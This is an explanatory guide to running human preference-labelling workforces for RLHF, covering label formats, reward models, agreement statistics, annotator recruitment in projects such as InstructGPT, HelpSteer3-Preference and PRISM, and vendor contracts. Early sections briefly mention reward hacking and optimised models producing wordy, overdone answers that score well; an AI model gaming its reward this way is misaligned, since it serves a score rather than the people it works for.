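# Managing Human Preference-Labelling Workforces: Prompts, Assignment, Overlap and Disagreement

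## What preference labelling is and who takes part

Preference labelling means reading two answers an AI language model has given to the same prompt and recording which one is better. AI developers pay people to do this, often for tens of thousands of comparisons at a time, and train their models on the results. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning means training a system by rewarding what it does well. In RLHF the reward comes from people's judgements, because nobody knows how to write a rule that computes whether an answer is helpful or tactful.

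Engineers who try to write such a rule anyway tend to get reward hacking, in which the system finds a way to score highly without serving the purpose of the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for asking people instead. Developers also ask people to write good answers for the model to imitate, but these take long to write, and a model that imitates has trouble outdoing the people it copies. Comparing answers is easier than writing them. Someone who could not write a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is better. The survey dates the approach to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed working out a system's goal from comparisons between behaviours.

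### One item, from prompt to trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries judged the answers of 21 language models. The prompt is a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small model, answered only with the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The participant preferred GPT-4's response.

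An item is a prompt with two responses, the annotator is the person who chooses between them, and a label is the recorded choice. A label is only a comparison. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that both responses may be right or both wrong, and a model can still learn from which one was better.

Most items take longer to read than this one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 items that the chip maker NVIDIA collected and released. The average item has 2,638 characters of conversation and two responses of about 1,695 characters each, so the annotator has roughly a thousand English words to read before deciding. In a training project, the responses usually come from the model being trained or a closely related model (these are called on-policy responses), because models write differently and the labels should cover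 the kind of text the trained model will produce.

Next the developer builds a reward model. It takes an existing language model, removes the final layer, which predicts words, and puts in its place a layer that outputs one number. Given a prompt and a response, the reward model now returns a score, which is meaningless until training ties it to the labels. The tie is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

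P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa response 2.0 and the Zuma response 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose the Ramaphosa response about 82% of the time.

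Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labels that annotators gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.20 if the annotator chose Ramaphosa and 1.70 if the annotator chose Zuma. The resulting adjustment to the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted probability, so it is about four and a half times as large for the unexpected Zuma label (0.82) as for the Ramaphosa label (0.18). Larger adjustments for unexpected labels help the reward model correct its mistakes, but they also mean that a careless label does more damage on an easy item than on a close one.

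The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself. It also gives each response one score for everybody. Liu and colleagues note that this assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences, which in practice they do not. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says that the theorem behind fitting a single score requires consistent preferences, but real annotators' preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Developers still reduce these preferences to one number because a training algorithm can maximise it.

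In the last stage, the language model answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads these answers, so any bias in the labels, such as a preference for long responses, affects far more text than the annotators saw. The developer also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because the reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data, and strong optimisation tends to produce answers that it scores wrongly. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and overdone answers that score well but that people dislike. A reward model can fail in this way even if it predicts held-out labels accurately.

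Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same labels without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces each response's score with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.

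### Label formats

There are several ways to ask an annotator which response is better. The table shows four of them, with marks an annotator might give the South African item if Zuma is response A and Ramaphosa is response B.

| Format | Options | Possible mark |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A, B | B |
| Five-point scale with ties | A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better | B much better |
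| Six-point scale without ties | A much better, A better, A slightly better, B slightly better, B better, B much better | B much better |
| Separate ratings | A score from 1 to 5 for each response | A: 1, B: 5 |

The graded scales also record preference strength, meaning how much better the annotator thinks the preferred response is. Developers often discard this information. Lambert recounts that Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work on its Claude models, then reduced every answer to A or B to train the reward model. The grades are still useful for filtering and for checking the work, and some training methods use them.

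A tie option gives annotators an easy way to avoid hard comparisons, but without one, an annotator who sees no difference has to pick a response, and that choice, which may be random, is recorded like any other label. NVIDIA's team used a six-point scale with no tie, plus an option for when neither response is valid. Some items still ended up tied because the team averaged several annotators' marks for each item and rounded to the nearest whole number, so one slight preference for A and another for B could produce a zero. The team published those items but left them out of reward model training.

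Preference strength may also depend on who is marking. In the English and coding parts of the NVIDIA data, which one vendor supplied, the marks cluster at "better" on either side. In the multilingual part, which another vendor supplied, they cluster around the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its annotators to express clear preferences, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, so "slightly better" may not mean the same thing from both vendors.

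This problem is worse with separate ratings, because annotators must agree on what a 4 means across unrelated prompts. To train on ratings, a developer has to convert them into pairs, for instance by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Two responses that both got a 4 yield no pair. According to Lambert, nearly everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as extra information.

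Ordinary users also supply feedback by clicking thumbs-up buttons or choosing which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Nobody selects them for the task or gives them instructions.

### Who does what

The developer is the company or laboratory training the model. It decides what "better" should mean, chooses the prompts, arranges for models to generate the responses, and agrees on the written instructions with its vendor. A vendor is a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their labels to developers, usually in weekly batches under a contract. Some developers hire annotators directly instead. Annotators read items and label them. Reviewers check finished labels against the instructions, and may work for the vendor or the developer.

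NVIDIA's project sourced its annotators through two vendors, Scale AI for general, scientific and coding items and Translated for items in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five annotators labelled each item independently, and each wrote a one- or two-sentence justification. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model. In an earlier project in the same series, candidates had to pass a training course and trial assignments before joining, and the finished labels went through both automated checks and human review.

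Each annotator contributed between 19 and 32 labels on average, counting only the items that survived filtering. Wang and colleagues do not say how unevenly the annotators shared the work, but the average suggests that a project of this size may have little information about any one of them.

### Measuring agreement

When two annotators label the same item they may differ, and managers need a figure for how often. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it takes no account of luck: two people who never read the responses and flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

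kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the rate expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

In an invented example, a developer compares its new model with its old one on 100 prompts, always showing the new model's response as A. Two annotators label all 100 items.

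| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| First annotator: B | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The two annotators give the same label on 78 + 2 = 80 of the 100 items, an agreement rate of 80%. Each chooses A 88% of the time, so by chance they would both choose A on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.44% of items and both choose B on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44%. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.7888, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.7888) / (1 − 0.7888), or about 0.05. The annotators agree that the new model usually wins, but they barely agree on which prompts it lost, because they both choose B on only two items and would be expected to do so on one or two by chance.

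If the same 80% agreement had come from 40 items that both labellers marked A and 40 that both marked B, with the 20 disagreements split evenly, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.6.

Kappa also depends on how the responses are displayed. If the developer had shuffled the display, so that the new model's response appeared as A on a random half of the prompts, the same annotators making the same 100 judgements would have produced about as many As as Bs, and kappa would have been near 0.6 instead of 0.05. Both values are correct, but kappa measures whether the annotators can pick out the exceptions to a general rule when the order is fixed, and whether they choose the same response when it is shuffled. Shuffling is the better default because annotators may favour whichever response comes first. Kappas from different projects are comparable only if the projects displayed and coded the responses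 in the same way.

On a graded scale, plain kappa treats "A slightly better" against "B slightly better" as no less serious than "A much better" against "B much better". Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost that grows with distance, and compares the total cost with the total to expect by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed cost / cost expected by chance)

Wang and colleagues use quadratic weights, so the penalty for a disagreement is the square of the distance between the two labels. They code the six options as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. If distances are taken on those codes, a −1 against a 1 has a penalty of 4 and a −3 against a 3 has a penalty of 36. A 1 against a 3 also has a penalty of 4, although those two annotators prefer the same response. If the developer is going to reduce the labels to A or B for training, only disagreement about direction matters, and weighted kappa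 does not separate it from disagreement about strength. It makes sense to report the plain agreement rate on direction as well.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for the whole dataset and 0.857 for the multilingual part, which is very high for judgements of this kind. They calculated it after keeping the three most similar labels for each item and dropping items where even those three were far apart, and they say this filtering partly explains the result. Because the figures describe only the data they kept, two of their annotators would probably agree less on a new item.

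### Human labels beside AI feedback in 2026

A developer can also have a language model make the comparisons, which is called AI feedback. The first argument for it is price. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, and an AI label less than one cent. After early doubts about whether it worked, AI feedback became the default.

Lambert also repeats a rule of thumb from the early debates that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not a bias that runs through all of them, which is one argument for keeping some people involved.

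People still label preferences, though it is hard to say how many of the labels are theirs. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert judges that models have largely replaced people at writing example answers, but that the evidence on preference labels is mixed. Academic comparisons find AI labels about as good as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert allows that this advantage may lie partly in the prompts or in signals from users. Recent studies he cites got their best results by sending hard items to people and the rest to AI, but no study has established the right balance across subjects.

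Grading rubrics have also changed the work. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a language model scores each response against it. The publisher Manning, summarising Lambert's chapter, says rubrics can extend reinforcement learning to tasks without answers that can be clearly checked, such as creative writing or scientific reasoning. Developers can do without preference labels in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer, but Liu and colleagues stress that such checks do not capture tone, style or safety.

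Spending on human expertise is large and growing, but the published figures don't separate preference labelling from other work. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts the vendor Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Roughly two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the contractors who do the work, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are advertising $400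 an hour for attorneys to teach and grade models.

Much of this money probably pays for work other than choosing between A and B. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long article on Chinese data companies, describes demand moving from labelling to tasks, simulated working environments and programs that verify results. It also describes vendors supplying scoring rules and networks of experts. Spending on preference labels alone could be rising or falling within these totals, and no public data shows which.

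Developers publish little about how they collect the labels they buy. Lambert's chapter states that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The lecture on preferences says "very few" do, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. For the best-known commercial models, even the split between human and AI labels is unknown. Outsiders also hardly ever see the instructions given to annotators, so they cannot check whether a finished model's behaviour matches them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in 2022 but later deleted the document. Lambert recovered the copy now in circulation.

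## Deciding whose judgement is wanted and recruiting the annotators

A developer has to decide whose judgement it wants before it writes instructions or hires annotators. An annotator who marks a reply as harmful may be applying the company's policy, reporting what the reply would do to someone, or giving a personal opinion to be counted like a vote. The recorded label is the same in all three cases, but each case calls for different annotators and different questions, and disagreement between annotators means something different in each.

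*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls the three possibilities extension, evidence and authority. A made-up example helps to tell them apart. A parent asks a chatbot whether to let a 15-year-old have wine at family dinners. The chatbot replies that many families allow it and suggests a small glass with food. Annotators must judge whether this reply is harmful.

### What a label can stand for

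In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who would label every item themselves if they had the time. The right answer to the wine item is whatever the designers would say, so the developer should hire people who tend to agree with its staff, ask something like "Does this reply break our policy on alcohol and minors?", and check the answers against items the staff have labelled. If annotators disagree, someone has misread the policy or the policy is unclear, so keeping a majority label, the label that wins a vote among an item's annotators, is usually enough. Designers who dislike the result can overrule it. A diverse pool has no value of its own under this model, and Coyne would even expect the pool to lean towards people who resemble AI designers.

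Annotators can give evidence about two kinds of thing, which need nearly opposite pools of annotators. If "harmful" means that the advice is likely to damage the child's health, this is a question of fact, and the developer should hire people with relevant knowledge, such as paediatricians, and ask "Given what you know, is this reply likely to lead to harm?" Agreement between annotators is a reasonable check, because people judging the same fact should converge on an answer. Using the majority label is also defensible, by Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so a vote among people this unqualified is less accurate than one annotator's label.

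"Harmful" might instead mean that a community would consider the reply irresponsible. The developer can then survey a representative sample of its members, or hire people who know the community well and ask whether most of their neighbours would object. In this case, disagreement among annotators is part of the result. If 30% of French annotators and 70% of American ones object (invented figures), that information is lost when the developer records only the majority label. The developer should keep a soft label, the share of annotators who gave each answer, and has no reason to drop people for disagreeing with the staff or with each other.

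In the authority model, annotators decide what the chatbot should do, and their decision counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". For example, a panel of the public might be asked "Should the chatbot be allowed to give this reply?" Its answer would give the developer a reason to train the chatbot accordingly, even if staff thought the panel was wrong. The panel has to be a random or representative sample, because nobody elected it and it has no other claim to speak for anyone. Testing its members against staff answers would defeat the purpose. Coyne leaves open how to combine the panel's votes, because that depends on arguments about fairness. Majority rule is the usual default, though a group that loses every vote may deserve extra weight.

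Suppose five annotators label the wine item and three call it harmful. Under extension, where annotators apply the designers' judgement, the label is "harmful" unless the designers disagree, in which case the other two annotators were right. If the labels are used as evidence about health, the answer is "harmful", with modest confidence. If they are used as evidence about opinion, the estimate is that 60% of people consider the item harmful, but five annotators are far too few to trust that number. Under authority, where the annotators themselves decide, the outcome depends on a voting rule, which the developer should have set before anyone voted.

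Coyne advises choosing between the models by asking what would make an answer correct. Whether a medication dose is right is a matter of fact, while community standards determine whether it is offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music. No fact or community standard determines whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne leaves that to the company because it owns the product. Coyne leaves political controversies to the public, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won, but treats refusal as a matter for democratic input. This is the least convincing of the assignments, because a panel could vote for silence about a settled fact, and it isn't obvious why the vote would make that acceptable.

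### What published projects rely on, and the cost of mixing

Coyne sorts several well-known projects mainly by how their developers justified their choices. InstructGPT is the clearest case of extension. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne groups InstructGPT with two earlier papers on training from human comparisons, by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020).

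Coyne's main example of evidence is Anthropic's early work, in which Bai and colleagues (2022) let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. In the other example, a DeepMind project, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked annotators whether a reply broke specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. This could equally count as extension, because asking whether a reply breaks a rule the developer has chosen is close to asking "Which best fits company policy?", Coyne's own example of extension wording.

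On authority, Coyne points to Gordon and colleagues (2022), whose "jury learning" lets an engineer choose which groups determine a classifier's output and in what proportions, and to Ramesh and colleagues (2024), whose training method favours the groups that a model serves worst. A panel with authority could use either technique, but engineers still define the groups or the weighting, so neither is an example of a developer handing over a decision.

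Some combinations of models are contradictory. A developer can't treat annotators as independent representatives and also select them for agreeing with its staff. Extension and evidence also usually conflict because they aim at different standards, unless the designers themselves want to follow the facts or the community. Evidence and authority can be combined, and Coyne borrows a comparison with juries, whose verdicts carry weight both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are chosen at random.

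Coyne finds small conflicts of this kind in real projects. Anthropic wanted its annotators' independent judgement but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standards to apply. In its instructions for the final evaluations, it also told them to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This invited them to apply their own taste in a project meant to record the researchers' preferences.

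Coyne suspects that annotators often disagree partly because vague instructions leave them answering different questions. This is plausible but untested, and it can't explain all the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues note that the researchers on the 2020 summarisation project, who presumably knew what they were looking for, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

A more serious problem arises when a company tells the public that experts or ordinary people shaped its model while its own staff kept control. Coyne warns that responsibility for harm then seems to shift away from the company, although most of it remains there. The proposed remedy is to split the work by question, with a separate pool of annotators, instructions and voting rule for each. This takes more recruiting and computing, and someone still has to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy when combining the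 results. Coyne admits that this weighting problem is unsolved, though any single reward score already implies some weighting.

### Can a paid annotator hold authority?

Coyne argues that annotators could bind the developer even though they work for it and follow its rules, because an organisation can create roles that have power over it. Governments set up independent agencies and then do not interfere with them, and a developer could do the same once it had set the procedure.

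The reply does show that pay is no obstacle, since legislators and jurors are paid too. But an agency is independent because the law defines its powers and makes its members hard to dismiss. An annotator on an hourly contract has no such protection. The developer picks the prompts, can end the contract, and can delete labels it doesn't like. Coyne accepts that the developer probably has to consent to the annotators' authority and that it seldom does so explicitly.

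Written guidelines also affect whose judgement is collected when they define what counts as a better response. Rules about how to work, such as reading both responses and not using a chatbot, leave that decision with the annotators. Under NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues published in full, annotators choose mainly on overall helpfulness, followed by correctness and then clarity. If two responses still seem tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. Annotators who follow these rules well are doing skilled work, but they are applying NVIDIA's idea of a good answer.

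A paid annotator could hold authority as a member of a fairly selected panel if the developer let the panel set the standard, fixed the voting rule in advance and publicly committed to training on the result. The closest example in Coyne's survey is Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chooses written principles and a language model, rather than annotators, applies them to responses.

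*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing improvised annotator pools with panels chosen by lot (sortition) within demographic quotas. It adds that even these panels don't fully secure democratic legitimacy, because quotas are imperfect proxies for people's values. It would be more accurate for most developers to describe their labels as extension or evidence.

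### A small screened team: InstructGPT

InstructGPT is an old project by now, but OpenAI described its hiring in unusual detail. It took on about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, after a screening test in four parts:

- Candidates marked which prompts and responses were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the marks with their own.
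- Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They treated these as soft cutoffs and used judgement to make the final choice. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it wanted a team that could recognise offence against many kinds of people, but said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

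OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with contractors who did the job full time. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions as confusions came up. This design is sensible if the aim is to copy the researchers' judgement, but it covers few kinds of people. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35.

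It is hard to tell whether the screening test improved the labels. OpenAI also hired annotators from the same sources without screening them, to see whether the finished model pleased people who had not trained it. These unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and the screened ones 72.6%, a gap larger than the stated margins of error. The gap doesn't show that screening made the labels worse. Unless both groups labelled the same items, the unscreened group may have had easier ones. The test also selected people for matching the researchers and noticing sensitive content, which need not make them agree with each other. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a screened pool will be more consistent.

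### Specialist pools: HelpSteer3-Preference

A general pool of annotators can't judge every kind of item. Someone who doesn't program may prefer the tidier of two functions when only the other one runs. NVIDIA therefore divided its annotators by subject. Science and mathematics items required a degree in a relevant field, coding items required work experience in software engineering, and multilingual items required fluency in the language. The requirements for general items were less strict.

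The instructions also differed. Code annotators checked whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and multilingual annotators marked down responses in the wrong language. NVIDIA also told annotators to flag items outside their competence, so that general annotators would skip prompts that needed real programming.

In Coyne's terms, the entry requirements suit evidence about facts, while the ranked guidelines suit extension. The two are compatible if NVIDIA wanted qualified people to find out which response was correct. NVIDIA avoided most other kinds of question. It filtered out potentially unsafe items before labelling and told annotators in its guidelines to flag any that remained, along with requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The labels therefore provide little evidence about how to handle harmful requests.

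Most items had a narrower pool of annotators than the total of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions suggests. In the general part, 85% of annotators were in the United States (57.3%), the United Kingdom (16.9%) or Canada (10.8%), and the shares in the science part were nearly identical. In the coding part, 25.3% were in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. Much of the geographical spread came from the multilingual part, where no country supplied more than 13%. A developer who buys "annotators from 77 countries" should ask for the breakdown by type of item.

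Wang and colleagues credit their high agreement figures partly to strict recruitment, but they calculated those figures after filtering, so the figures can't show how much recruitment contributed.

### Samples of a population

If the labels are supposed to represent people's views, the developer has to say which people. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show how an overall average can mislead. In their invented example, one group chooses option A 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the groups, predicting 20% and 80%, still gets the overall share of 50% right. A sample only large enough to estimate the average can't reveal this error.

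Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they ordered samples of at least 300 people matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific's users elsewhere are concentrated in Europe and North America, so the team set up 33 separate national studies, with quotas to give each world region similar numbers, and balanced each study by gender where possible.

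PRISM's participants filled in a detailed survey about themselves before rating any responses, and a pseudonymous identifier links each rating to the rater's survey. The team gave participants no guidelines on what a good response is, so the ratings are reasonable evidence about opinion but a poor guide to any company's policy.

Even with these quotas, the whole sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and the census-matched samples were also somewhat skewed. Kirk and colleagues call the participation "thin" because people who give feedback do not usually share in the profits.

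Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, used a commercial vendor instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The target population was each country's users of generative AI, rather than the census population that PRISM aimed at in two countries. Meta gave the vendor target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity. The annotators' instructions were to rely only on their own opinion and not to consider what the company might value.

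The vendor missed the demographic targets by a wide margin. Meta ran a second wave aimed at the groups that were short, then used an algorithm to pick a balanced subset in each country. The subsets contain 2,215 people, about 61% of the total, and match their targets on age, gender and ethnicity to within ten percentage points, but they are not balanced on education. For a separate survey, the polling firm YouGov had supplied Meta with 15,000 people in the same countries, matched on education and region as well. That survey was much shorter, with 20 prompts per person, and was available in local languages. Nationally representative samples seem much harder to get for a labelling project than for a questionnaire.

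English was one barrier, because the vendor screened annotators for some knowledge of it. The task instructions were in English, and Meta wanted explanations in English that its auditors could read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent people in places where English is not spoken. The auditing may have narrowed the pool further. Meta removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks, and if weak English made an explanation look careless, some of them may have been removed for their English rather than for careless work. Comparing the pool's make-up before and after such removals would show whether they narrowed it.

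Instead of recruiting again, a developer can give more weight to annotators from underrepresented groups, as the sortition paper also proposes. Weighting costs less than recruiting, but it can't supply the views of people who never joined, and it relies on the few members of a group who did join being typical of it.

Quotas also help only if the chosen characteristics predict the labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, race, age and politics often matter for judgements of toxic or hateful language, but do not consistently explain differences on tasks such as rating how similar two words are. For judgements of offensiveness, one study it covers found that people's moral values mattered more than where they came from. For everyday chatbot requests, Meta's YouGov survey found wide differences within countries but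 little between them. A pilot on the project's own prompts is a better guide to which quotas are worth paying for than a standard list of demographic categories.

### Small trained pools and large open ones

The table compares the pools. Each mean is a published total divided by the number of annotators. NVIDIA's total counts the three labels it kept for each item. Anthropic's totals come from Zhang and colleagues.

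| Project | Annotators | Typical work per annotator | Condition of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | About 1,300 ranking tasks (mean) | Four-part screening test |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | About 1,500 comparisons (mean) | Varied and sophisticated conversations with the model |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 | About 19 labels kept (mean) | Degree, work experience or fluency, depending on subject |
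| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 comparisons (median) | Adult English speaker on Prolific, within quotas |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 67 comparisons (median) | Some English, then ten practice tasks |

A small pool helps with consistency mainly because managers can get to know each annotator. Suppose an annotator agrees with colleagues 73% of the time. Measured on 1,300 labels, that figure has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. On 19 labels the margin is about 20 points, too wide to tell whether a low score reflects carelessness or chance. Whatever the size of the pool, each annotator will still be inconsistent with themselves at times. Xu and Jurgens cite Abercrombie and colleagues (2025), who found across four language tasks that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time.

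Large pools cover a wider range of opinion. In a team of 40, each person supplies 2.5% of the labels on average, so one person's dislike of bullet points can affect the reward model. Even a random sample of 40 people would estimate an evenly split opinion only to within about 15 percentage points, and having them label more items would not make them more representative of the public. With 1,500 people the margin falls to about 2.5 points, but only if they all judge the same item. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so although the pool is diverse, each item's label is one person's opinion. This is a problem if the labels are meant to represent the judgement of a panel.

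Cost depends on how much preparation each annotator needs. Ten practice conversations add a lot of overhead for someone who then completes 26, the median in Community Alignment, but very little for a contractor who will rank responses for months. PRISM kept preparation light. It paid £9 an hour for sessions that averaged 70 minutes, or about £15,750 in wages for the whole dataset and 58 pence for each of its 27,172 rated turns. Community Alignment's vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Most training projects would pay more per rated turn than PRISM, which instructed its models to answer in 50 words or fewer, whereas a HelpSteer3-Preference annotator had to read about a thousand words before choosing.

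## Contracting a vendor and scheduling the batches

Many developers buy their labels from a vendor, and they do so on a deadline because the annotators are judging a model that will soon change. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes such a purchase from the buyer's side, though it is one practitioner's account of a fast-moving market.

### Finding a vendor and agreeing the terms

Vendors can organise only a limited number of qualified annotators at once, so they choose between customers. Lambert compares finding a vendor to getting scarce NVIDIA chips, where it helps to know the right people. Vendors seek out well-known laboratories for their reputations and future budgets, while a new team with a small order may have to wait. Vendors often discount the first batches to win repeat business, so a buyer should compare quotes at the full price.

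Lambert also reports that some vendors delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that others advertised customers they had never worked for. Two easy precautions are to talk to a vendor's earlier customers and to pay for each batch on delivery instead of in advance.

Vendor contracts often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data. A developer that wants to release its labels, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer3-Preference, has to negotiate permission before signing.

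The buyer and the vendor then agree on written instructions, including priorities and awkward cases. OpenAI's researchers answered the InstructGPT annotators' questions themselves, but many annotators now don't know whose model they are judging. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge based on interviews with more than 30 data workers, found that vendors routinely give projects code names and call the customer only "the client". Questions go to the vendor's managers, who may not know the answer. One worker described asking for guidance and getting a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, captioned "Use your judgment." A buyer should name a staff member to answer annotators' questions, through the vendor if necessary, and add the answers to the instructions.

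Vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book labellers for popular subjects such as mathematics and coding well in advance. A buyer that wants to start a month later may not be able to move its booking.

### Six weeks of deliveries

Lambert's example is a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, examining the early labels to find where annotators have misunderstood the task and correcting the instructions. Lambert expects buyers to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones. The table illustrates such a contract with invented numbers, assuming 50,000 labels at $10 each.

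| Week | Labels delivered | Share discarded | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 50% | Reads labels by hand and corrects the instructions |
| 2 | 6,000 | 30% | Trains a trial reward model and reports problems to the vendor |
| 3 | 8,000 | 15% | Starts training the language model |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% | Tests the new model and prepares it for labelling |
| 5 | 11,000 | 5% | Collects labels on the new model's responses |
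| 6 | 11,000 | 5% | Collects more labels on the new model's responses |

This developer discards 7,100 labels and uses 42,900, so each label it uses costs about $11.66. It should leave the discarded labels out of training but not delete them, because the early mistakes show which instructions confused people.

Lambert's target is for the labels to be visibly improving the model by week four or five. To meet it, the developer needs working training code and evaluations before the first delivery, or it can't tell the vendor what to change in time. A first-time team may reach the last weeks without any improvement and then have to keep collecting labels on responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks that even for experienced buyers, millions of dollars' worth of this data likely never contributes to a final model.

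### Why a delay makes labels stale

Labels are most useful on responses from the current model (on-policy responses), and those change as the model learns. Suppose the starting model opens most of its answers with an apology. The first labels train the reward model to give apologies a low score, and the model then learns to stop apologizing. Its new responses differ from one another in other ways. For example, one might contain an invented reference. More labels on the old model's apologies would not help the reward model detect invented references.

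In the invented schedule, the new model is ready for labelling at the end of week four. If training runs two weeks late, all 22,000 labels from weeks five and six will be for the old model's responses. Those labels make up 44% of the order and include the ones made when the annotators are most practised.

Staleness is a matter of degree, since successive versions of a model usually have a lot in common. People in the field also repeat the rule more confidently than the evidence warrants. Lambert says that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented", citing developers who trained in several rounds and work by Malik and colleagues (2025), who found such data better for RLHF than popular public datasets that mix responses from many models.

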